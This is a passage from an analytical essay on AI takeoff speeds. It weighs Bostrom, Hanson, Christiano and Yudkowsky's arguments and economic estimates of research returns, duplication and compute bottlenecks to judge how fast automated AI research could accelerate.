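Benthall examined prediction, which almost any intelligent system needs, to try to show that self-improvement must eventually become very difficult. In his model an AI can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or get better data. Accuracy and speed have limits, and an AI cannot choose better starting assumptions without already knowing something about the world. That leaves data and faster hardware, which have to come from outside. This is a good reason to think an isolated AI would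 get stuck. But we can infer little from these limits about how far above human ability it would be by then, and an AI with money could buy hardware and data from the rest of the world.

There is also little evidence on how strongly progress responds to effort. *Superintelligence 6* compares government funding for renewable energy with measures of technological progress. Funding jumped around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several of the progress curves stayed almost straight. This suggests that a sudden rush of investment into a promising AI project might not produce an equally sudden rise in its pace. It doesn't show that the money was wasted, because research can take years to affect a product.

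### What a project gets from everyone else

Tomasik doubts that one can separate a project from the world as neatly as Bostrom's equation does. The 15 or so people behind IBM's Watson, for example, relied on tools that millions of others had made.

But the tools already existed when the team began, and past work affects a takeoff differently from continuing work. If everyone outside the project had stopped working that day, the team would still have had its programming languages, chips and text, and would have lost only later improvements. O(world) measures this continuing help, which may have been much smaller than the stock of earlier work. Tomasik's example is therefore strong evidence that existing research capacity helps a project start from a high level, but weaker evidence that the project needs continuing help from outside.

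His other reply was that a machine worth 10,000 engineers would probably join an even larger field. Whether the machine has passed crossover depends on how much of the field's work its project can use. Suppose the field has 30,000 people and 500 work on the project. The machine contributes more than everyone else if the project can use less than about a third of the other 29,500 people's work. In an open field, where researchers publish their methods and share their code, the machine would probably fall short of crossover. If companies kept their best methods secret, it could easily be past crossover, even though the field would still do three times as much research as the machine.

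Secrecy would bring that crossover forward because the project would get less outside help, even though its machine would be no better. A project can therefore pass crossover while still doing far less research than the rest of the world. In the constant-difficulty example, suppose the world does 1,000 units of research a year, of which only 10 help the project. At crossover, after 12.9 years, the AI does 10 units a year, or 1% of what the world does. It would match the whole world only at a level of 20,000, after about 91 years, even if everyone else's output never grew.

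### Hanson's objection

In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Robin Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost all mental work better than people. He mainly objected to the idea that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being stronger than everyone together. Because the rest of the world would be trying to innovate too, he argued, the project would need a huge advantage at innovation that nobody else had.

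Hanson accepted that better software makes it easier to write more software. But if this feedback works almost as well outside the project as inside it, the rest of the world speeds up too, and the project gains little advantage. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would stop others from building on them, but it would also lose the income from selling them.

Hanson's deeper reason was his view of intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, most of which need many separate skills, or modules. On this view, improving a system in general would mean improving thousands of modules, which is too much work for one project. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, said that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Tomasik also quotes Anders Sandberg, who adds that as knowledge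 grows, a project needs more kinds of specialist, which sets a minimum size for any team that hopes to lead in everything.

The modules argument looks weaker now. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned to translate, summarise and write simple code by training only to predict the next piece of text. Its developers did not have to build a module for each skill. An AI that can copy itself could also train each copy in a different specialty, which would provide Sandberg's specialists without hiring anyone. Neither reply affects the point about feedback outside the project. If rival companies have similar AI systems, each can use its own to do research, and none gains a lead just because AI research has sped up.

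In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supports his view with evidence that innovation mostly consists of many small steps, such as the finding that a few large leaps do not dominate academic citations in any field. This evidence makes a sudden lead less likely, but citations measure how much other researchers use a paper rather than how much it improves a machine.

### Weaker AI comes first

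In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018), an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a related argument that doesn't depend on modules. He reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first. That AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast as its successor could. The first incredibly powerful AI would then appear in a world that had been changing rapidly for some time.

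Christiano called this a slow takeoff and gave it a testable definition. In the version AI Impacts quotes, world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate. On Bostrom's scale, Christiano's slow takeoff would usually count as moderate.

In Christiano's picture, the rest of the world also becomes more productive as AI improves. Suppose a project employs 1% of all researchers, and its new AI makes each of them ten times as productive. If everyone else works without AI, the project does about a tenth as much research as the rest of the world. If weaker AI has already made everyone else eight times as productive, the project does only about an eightieth as much. The new AI is equally capable in both cases, but in the second the project is much further from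 overtaking the rest of the world. The weaker AI would also have made the new AI arrive sooner, by speeding up the research that led to it.

Christiano therefore said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, where "sooner" is relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online, and Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects later, counting from today. Both can be right, since a gradual takeoff may start earlier than a sudden one and still peak later.

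*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the heir to Hanson's gradualism, but reports that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Thresholds in ability

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he did not think its effect would be only slightly smaller. For example, Fermi's pile produced no useful power an hour before it sustained a nuclear chain reaction, even though it was almost able to sustain one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their successful aircraft. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, came before AlphaFold 2, but he thought only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

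Bostrom had described how a threshold like this could arise inside an AI. Suppose an AI has one part with specialised methods for particular problems and another that reasons generally, and it always uses the better of their two answers. The specialised part performs at a constant 50, while the general part starts at 10 and improves by 20% a month. The system as a whole doesn't improve for almost nine months, until the general part overtakes the specialised one. By month 18, the system performs at about 266.

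A comment on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that the difficulty of improving the general part never fell in such a case. An observer who tested the general part would have expected the change, which would surprise anyone watching only the whole system. In the example, the growth rate also rises suddenly, but ability does not jump instantly, so other projects might have time to respond.

The most disputed example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are not radically different from chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build a technological civilisation, whereas people designing AI will try to make it useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a small change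 to a brain that made a vast range of new skills possible, and that engineers might find a similar one, whatever they were aiming for.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* proposes a thought experiment to separate these views, in which people breed monkeys over many generations, always selecting those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect their progress to be much more continuous than our ancestors' was, whereas the essay slightly favours a similar jump. Nobody can run the experiment, and human evolution is a single case that cannot settle what would happen under different selection.

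Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would have time to transform the economy. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay in using it came from regulation and bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. This objection is stronger against Christiano's measure, world output, than against the idea that weaker AI will speed up AI research. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a program write its code, so research could speed up considerably while the rest of the economy barely changed.

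Investment can have thresholds too. Yudkowsky imagined a company that uses an early AI for a dozen minor experiments. The next version is noticeably better at improving AI systems, so the company gives it ten times as much computing power. A modest gain in ability would then greatly increase the effort put into the next gain. In Bostrom's terms, O(project) would jump because the system had become worth investing in.

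Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to do a task and five to check an AI's attempt at it, and has to do the whole task by hand whenever the attempt fails. An AI that succeeds less than half the time saves no time. At a 60% success rate the average time falls to nine hours, and at 90% to six. If a small further improvement then makes the AI so reliable that the researcher can stop checking, the time falls from about five hours to zero. But researchers would probably stop checking the easiest tasks first, which would spread this last gain over a longer period.

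## 2017–2020: How much progress additional researchers bring

Bostrom's equation leaves open how much faster a field advances when more people work on it, and how much harder its problems get as they solve them. Economists have tried to measure both, because they think long-run economic growth depends on new ideas. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, for example from 3% a year to 6%. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised economies, where research effort had risen greatly but growth had not sped up. His alternative was the equation

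dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets how much each of them discovers. The duplication exponent λ expresses how research output rises with the number of researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, progress rises with the square root of their number, as in the earlier example of AI researchers who duplicate one another's work. The last symbol, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

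growth rate = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves that percentage, and if β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth.

### A fixed and a growing number of researchers

With L fixed, this is the earlier equation dA/dt = bA^p with p equal to 1 − β, so any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. If technology starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate g, then after t years

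A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

The table shows what a fixed group of researchers achieves in 50 years if g is 10% a year.

| β | Level after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 5% |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate λn/β, because L^λ then rises at the same rate as A^β. A growing research community should therefore produce steady exponential progress, even if each discovery is harder than the last.

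If λ is 1, a single permanent doubling of the research community doubles the growth rate at once, but the rate then gradually returns to its old value. Technology ends up 2^(1/β) times as advanced as it would have been, which is 32 times if β is 0.2 but only 1.26 times if β is 3. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would take 14 years to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. A temporary boost to growth could therefore outlast any plausible takeoff.

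Part of the growth in rich countries has come from boosts of this kind. US income per person has grown roughly 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones attributes about 0.7 percentage points of that to a rising share of people doing research, and only 0.3 to population growth. The share cannot rise forever, so he thinks growth could slow markedly unless something such as AI takes over part of the research.

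### Measuring rising difficulty

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how research productivity has changed in several fields. They divided research and development spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", then divided each field's yearly improvement by that number.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year.

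Because wages may overstate or understate changes in researchers' talent, the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) by Bloom and colleagues repeats the calculation with wages rising 1% a year faster. The table gives those results, with a last column calculated from β, assuming λ is 1. Where a crop has two figures, they come from two measures of the research on it.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Eventual gain from doubling the researchers |
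|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.8% | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Whole US economy | 4.1% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Corn yields | 5.2% or 8.9% | 3.8 or 6.4 | 20% or 11% |
| Soybean yields | 3.4% or 6.3% | 2.9 or 5.5 | 27% or 13% |
| Wheat yields | 2.3% or 5.1% | 2.6 or 5.7 | 31% or 13% |
| Cotton yields | 2.4%, or a rise of 2.3% | 1.8 or −1.7 | 47%, or no limit |

Research productivity fell at similar rates in chips and corn, but chips improved far more. Crop yields about doubled between 1960 and 2015, while chip density doubled more than 20 times. The 18-fold increase in researchers over that many doublings means that each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

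The 18-fold figure bears on Kurzweil's suggestion that chips might get harder to improve as fast as machines get smarter. In the version of Solomonoff's series where AI does all the research and doubles its speed each time, an extra 14% of work per doubling extends the total from four years to about 4.7. The count of researchers leaves out improvements in their design software. If better software made each researcher five times as productive, the work per doubling rose by about 23%, and the series would take 5.2 years. On these assumptions, the growing difficulty of improving chips would hardly slow a fast takeoff. Duplicated work among AI researchers, or time spent building factories, could matter much more.

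For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research by scientific publications on a disease and progress by years of life saved. Research productivity for cancers and heart disease fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25. They also counted new drugs, though this measure treats minor and major treatments as equal. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose ninefold, while the number of new drugs per effective researcher fell to a fifth of its starting level, having recovered from an eleventh in 2007.

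### Disputes over the measures

Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the chip figures are based on the assumption that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data imply that researchers became about 64,000 times as productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that, since a chip is about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, it is not surprising that adding another 32 million times the original density takes 25 times as many people as adding the first increment did.

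Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth. Percentage improvement is the more useful measure for a takeoff, because an AI that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips, whatever its starting level. The relevant quantity is therefore how much research each doubling takes.

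The objection is stronger for medicine, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there in years of life instead. Guzey and colleagues calculate that between 1975 and 2006 medical research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 if progress means percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if each extra year of life takes exponentially more ideas than the last. Bloom and colleagues answered that if exponentially growing research produces only linear progress, as Chollet claimed for science, then exponential progress must be even harder to achieve.

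The figure for the whole economy looks weakest because it uses total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In the United States, this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors per chip rose 38-fold. A recession, a badly run industry or a free product such as Wikipedia can lower it without any loss of knowledge.

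The growth in research input is also uncertain. Companies such as Intel and IBM do much research unrelated to packing transistors onto chips. When Bloom and colleagues excluded it, the 18-fold increase fell to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions about talent and bureaucracy could remove the increase. However, they present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant.

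More recent work separates inventing something from profiting from it. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms' productivity still grew along with their patents, but the part of productivity growth that patents did not explain had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might have become harder to sell. This evidence isn't conclusive, because firms may also have learned to split their ideas into more patents. If ideas have become harder to sell, that should matter less for AI research, where a laboratory can use a better training method as soon as it finds one.

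### What past research leaves for AI

Past research gives later researchers knowledge and tools, but it also uses up the easier discoveries. The exponent 1 − β is the net result of these two effects, and the measurements above cannot separate them. Jones notes that earlier discoveries make researchers better at adding to technology in absolute terms if the exponent is positive, and make further additions harder if it is negative.

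Suppose an AI that does a fixed amount of research can join either of two fields, one where technology is at level 1 and another where people have already raised it to level 10. The table compares the AI's progress in the second field with its progress in the first.

| β | Absolute progress per year | Percentage progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0 | 10 times as fast | The same |
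| 0.2 | 6.3 times as fast | 0.63 times as fast |
| 1 | The same | A tenth as fast |
| 3 | A hundredth as fast | A thousandth as fast |

Whenever β is positive, as it is in nearly all the estimates, the AI makes slower percentage progress in a well-researched field. But it also starts from a level ten times higher. If β is 0.2 and the AI's progress at level 1 would be 10% a year, it needs about 29 years to get from 1 to 10 by itself and another 46 to get from 10 to 100. If people have already reached level 10, the AI gets to 100 after 46 years instead of 76. In this equation, past human research always means that technology reaches a given level sooner, even when it makes the AI's own contribution look slow.

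β might be different for AIs than for humans. Some of the measured difficulty probably comes from the growing amount of training that people need, which copied AIs could skip. They would still face any difficulty in the problems themselves, such as the need for larger experiments.

### Population and technology over the long run

The best evidence that more minds can make progress accelerate covers a much longer period. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer compared population and technology over the past million years. According to Forethought, he found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. For example, if a population of 10 million grows by 0.01% a year, a population of 100 million would grow by 0.1%, and the doubling time would fall from about 7,000 years to 700. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology,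 and better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but the comparison covers very few regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

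Kremer's loop worked because new ideas led to more potential researchers. If population (L) rises in proportion to technology (A), Jones's equation gives faster-than-exponential growth when λ is greater than β. Such growth is hard to reconcile with a β near 3, unless population rose much more than proportionally or discoveries were easier in the distant past. The loop has since weakened because people in richer countries now tend to have fewer children.

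*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* offers a way to reconcile this history with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. Ideas do get harder to find, but over most of history people have more than made up for this by getting better at finding them and devoting more resources to the search. On this view, the slowdown of the last 50 years is the exception. But the number of researchers was still growing during that slowdown, so a larger research community does not guarantee acceleration.

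### Tasks that only people can do

AI could restart the loop by supplying researchers directly, but it may not be able to do every part of the job. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models both production and research as collections of tasks that machines take over one by one. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit production or research as a whole.

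Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten tasks, and every discovery needs the same amount of each. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does them almost instantly. All 100 people can move to the tenth task, where only ten worked before. Research becomes ten times as fast, but no faster, however good the AI is at its nine tasks. Doubling the staff to 200 would double the pace again. Human research capacity can therefore still determine how fast research progresses long after AI does most of the work.

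The limit can still be very high. If AI takes over 99 of 100 such tasks, the same people can support research at 100 times the old pace. If it takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the limit doubles every year with no additional people. If AI eventually does the last task too, the number of people no longer limits the pace of research.

### Estimates for AI research

Recent estimates for AI are of the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows steadily, r equals λ/β, so if λ is 1, r is about 5 for chips and about a third for the whole economy. If r is above 1 for AI software, better software might supply enough additional AI research to keep progress accelerating.

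*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that r can be calculated from the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. It cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability has been falling by a factor of 3 a year, and that the staff of leading laboratories has been growing two- to threefold a year. If staff numbers measure effort, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, if staff doubles each year, and 1 if it triples. The next table adds the other estimates of efficiency growth that the paper cites.

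| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if staff doubles each year | r if staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (training) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all software improvements) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Most of these values are near 1, but some are above it and others below. Estimates for other kinds of software are similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, whose median estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program, though none differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

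The duplication exponent is also low in the field with the best data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a λ of about 0.4 from the same study for people working on the chess program Stockfish. At that value, doubling the number of programmers would raise the rate of progress by about 32%. *GATE* assumes that doubling the money spent would raise it by only 10%, because much of the money would not turn into additional research labour.

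Even if r is 1, progress in AI software has depended heavily on new staff. Suppose efficiency has been tripling each year along with the number of researchers, and laboratories stop hiring while AI contributes nothing. With λ and β both at 1, efficiency would rise about fourfold over the next three years instead of 27-fold. With both at 0.4, it would rise about eightfold. Since r is the same in both cases, r alone cannot determine how much a hiring freeze would slow progress.

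*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that all these estimates measure how cheaply developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run also depends on the cost of running the model. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some apparent software gains may be due to larger experiments. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) therefore models AI progress with two inputs, researchers and computing power. If researchers were responsible for only half of the doublings in the threefold yearly gain, an r of 1.6 would become 0.8.

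It is also unclear whose work to count. Laboratory staff may have tripled in a year, but laboratories use ideas from universities and neighbouring fields, which grow more slowly. If the relevant research community grew by only 30% in a year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 4. But a wide definition could include many people whose work contributed nothing to AI.

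## 2021–2025: What changes when AI researchers outnumber human ones

How much AI speeds up a field depends on how many researchers the field already has. Suppose a developer adds 100,000 researcher-equivalents at once, where each is the amount of AI work that equals one person's research. Suppose also that output is proportional to the square root of the total workforce, as in Jones's research equation with a duplication exponent λ of 0.5. The table uses this square root to measure speed.

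| People in the field | Speed with people alone | Speed after adding 100,000 researcher-equivalents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 318 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 332 | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 | 316 | 447 | 1.4 times |

The field of 10,000 people gets a much smaller boost than the field of 1,000 because it was already moving three times as fast. After the boost it is only 4% faster than the smaller field, since AIs make up more than 90% of the workforce in both. A larger human field therefore makes the boost smaller but hardly changes the speed that follows, as long as AIs greatly outnumber people. In the last row, where people are still half the workforce, the final speed is 41% higher than in the first.

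AI already at work affects the jump in the same way as extra people. If weaker AI had already added 30,000 researcher-equivalents to the field of 1,000 people, the next 70,000 would make the field only 1.8 times as fast. The final speed would still be 318, but the field would have reached it in stages, much as Christiano expected.

### How large the AI workforce might be

Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can run many copies on the same chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective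 workforce of each leading laboratory will start growing within a year or two, from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

However, a copy may do much less than a human researcher in the same time. The first AI able to do all of the work might have to think for thousands of seconds to achieve what an expert does in one. Eth and Davidson note that 10 million copies would then initially do only as much as a few thousand experts.

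The largest recent comparison comes from a September 2026 paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* compares the thousands of researchers at leading companies with the AI equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, which one developer's current computers could support. This assumes that AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems.

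The speed-up depends heavily on how much each AI costs to run. Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers and enough chips for 3 million expert-level AIs at today's running cost. With λ at 0.5, the AIs would make its research 32 times as fast. If an expert-level AI cost 1,000 times as much to run, the company could run only 3,000 of them, and its research would be 41% faster. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, the cost would fall 1,000-fold in five years. The company would still end up with millions of AI researchers, but the speed-up would build over several years unless AI accelerated the efficiency gains.

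The comparison also assumes that all of a developer's computing power runs AI researchers, although training, experiments and paying customers need the same chips. If these took half, the AI workforce would be half as large, but with λ at 0.5 its output would fall by only 29%. Using chips to run AI researchers also leaves fewer for testing those researchers' ideas, which could be a more serious problem.

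The size of the human workforce is uncertain too. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software. Adding a million researcher-equivalents to a field of 300,000 would only double its speed, while adding them to a company of 3,000 would make it 18 times as fast. Eth and Davidson think the vast majority of the wider group are not working on improving the best systems, which favours the smaller baseline. But laboratories also use ideas from outside, so the right baseline is probably between the two.

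### Davidson's takeoff model

AI is unlikely to take over research all at once. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models a gradual transition and measures takeoff from 20% automation. Davidson assumes that training an AI to do a given share of cognitive tasks takes a certain amount of effective compute (software-adjusted computing power). The length of the takeoff depends on the ratio between the effective compute needed for all tasks and that needed for 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute grows.

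As AI learns to do more tasks, it adds to the research behind better chips and software, so effective compute grows faster during the takeoff. For example, suppose effective compute must grow 10,000-fold for the takeoff to finish. If it grows tenfold a year, roughly its recent pace according to Genewein and colleagues, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI triples that pace once effective compute has grown 100-fold, the second half takes eight months instead of two years, and the takeoff lasts two years and eight months. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, though he thought much shorter and much longer takeoffs were possible.

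AI speeds up research only slightly at the start of this period. If every task is essential, as in the earlier ten-task example, automating 20% of them makes research only 25% faster, while automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The existing research community therefore has much more influence over the early part of Davidson's takeoff than over the end. The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the distance, because nobody can yet measure how much computing power an AI would need to do every cognitive task.

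### Whether progress keeps accelerating

The number of researchers affects the size of the first jump, but whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on how much harder each further improvement is. To isolate this question, Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Software here includes training methods, data, network designs and the programs built around a model. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, where r is the returns to software research, measured as doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort. With twice as many AI researchers, that doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

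Eth and Davidson guess that the first AI workforce might cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two. The next table uses one month for the first doubling and holds r constant.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 31 months | 85 years |
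| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and the total time is finite, as in Solomonoff's series. If r is below 1, progress slows from the first doubling, but the difference takes time to become large. An r of 0.7 still gives a 32-fold gain within a year, only six months later than an r of 1.2. The next 32-fold gain takes more than three and a half years with an r of 0.7 and about ten weeks with an r of 1.2.

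The number of people in the field hardly affects these times once AIs greatly outnumber them. In the opening example, the field of 10,000 people would complete its first doubling only 4% sooner than the field of 1,000.

### Estimates of r

For AI that recognises images, Eth and Davidson use the research group Epoch's estimate that r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also make a rougher check. Typical algorithms for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of people working in US programming grew by about 7%, which implies an r of around 4.

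These figures mostly leave out entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think including them might double r, as might including improvements made after the main training run. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because growing computing power may have produced some of the past gains. This moves the bottom of the range below the threshold, so their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends on how much the extra computing power contributed to those gains.

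*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites later central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. It calculates that if r stayed in this range and nothing else limited progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today in about a year and a half. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also presents estimates for three fields, but stresses that they fall on both sides of 1 and that the data on research effort and progress are very imperfect. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the question, since a change in r from 1.2 to 0.9 would turn acceleration into slowdown.

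Even a high r could not last forever, because a fixed number of chips can support only so much intelligence. In a follow-up for Forethought in August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how much progress would come before this limit took effect. They thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but was somewhat unlikely to fit in more than ten.

Existing research can also affect a takeoff through these limits. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI can do all of the research, the less likely r is to have already fallen below 1. But this depends on how much room for improvement is left in the software, and human researchers use up some of it before AI takes over. If they reach full automation mainly by making software more efficient, they leave less room than if they reach it by buying more chips. A large research community could therefore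 make the takeoff start earlier but also end sooner.

### A speed-up that doesn't sustain itself

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that automating AI research would speed it up even without an intelligence explosion. A technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calculates the effect for an r of 0.7 and no growth in computing power. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports the result as 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation.

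The table above shows how this can happen. If the doubling time falls from six months to one, and each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, software doubles about five and a half times in the first year. At the old pace it would have doubled twice, so the year brings about 2.7 years of software progress. Progress takes more than a year to slow to its old pace, and by then software is over 60 times as efficient. The note used other inputs, but its 3.5 years also come mainly from the initial jump.

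Existing research capacity therefore matters more when r is below 1. The total gain depends on the first jump, which is smaller if many people or capable AIs are already doing the research. Calculating the jump directly from no AI help to full automation will overstate it, because AI will already be doing much of the work before full automation.

If computing power keeps growing, the speed-up can last. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, assumes that it continues to grow at a constant exponential rate after automation. More chips then allow more AI researchers, and larger training runs make each of them better, so the workforce grows faster than the human one did. Better software adds still more research capacity, which improves the software further. As long as r is below 1, this feedback multiplies the rate of progress by

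1/(1 − r)

where r counts only the returns to research labour, excluding experiments. This is the outside-source formula from the reactor, with new chips in place of the neutron source. With r at 0.9, feedback makes progress ten times as fast, but progress still depends on the supply of chips.

Using his own quick guesses, Davidson estimated that software would improve 3.3 times as fast as before. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, AI as a whole would improve 2.1 times as fast. That speed-up would be large and lasting, but far smaller than the 32-fold speed-up one would expect from the number of AI researchers alone.

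### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If many more researchers have to share the same chips, the pace of progress may increase much less than their number does, a limit known as the compute bottleneck.

How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. An elasticity of 0 means adding more of one input does nothing without more of the other. The table shows what happens to effective research effort when the number of researchers rises but computing power does not, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

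| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers without more computing power eventually achieves almost nothing. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can replace any amount of computing power.

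*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at 2.58, using the staff numbers, pay and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which implies that the two are substitutes.

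A second version of the calculation gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments about as large as the leading models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which implies that researchers were a poor substitute for them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the worst case in the table.

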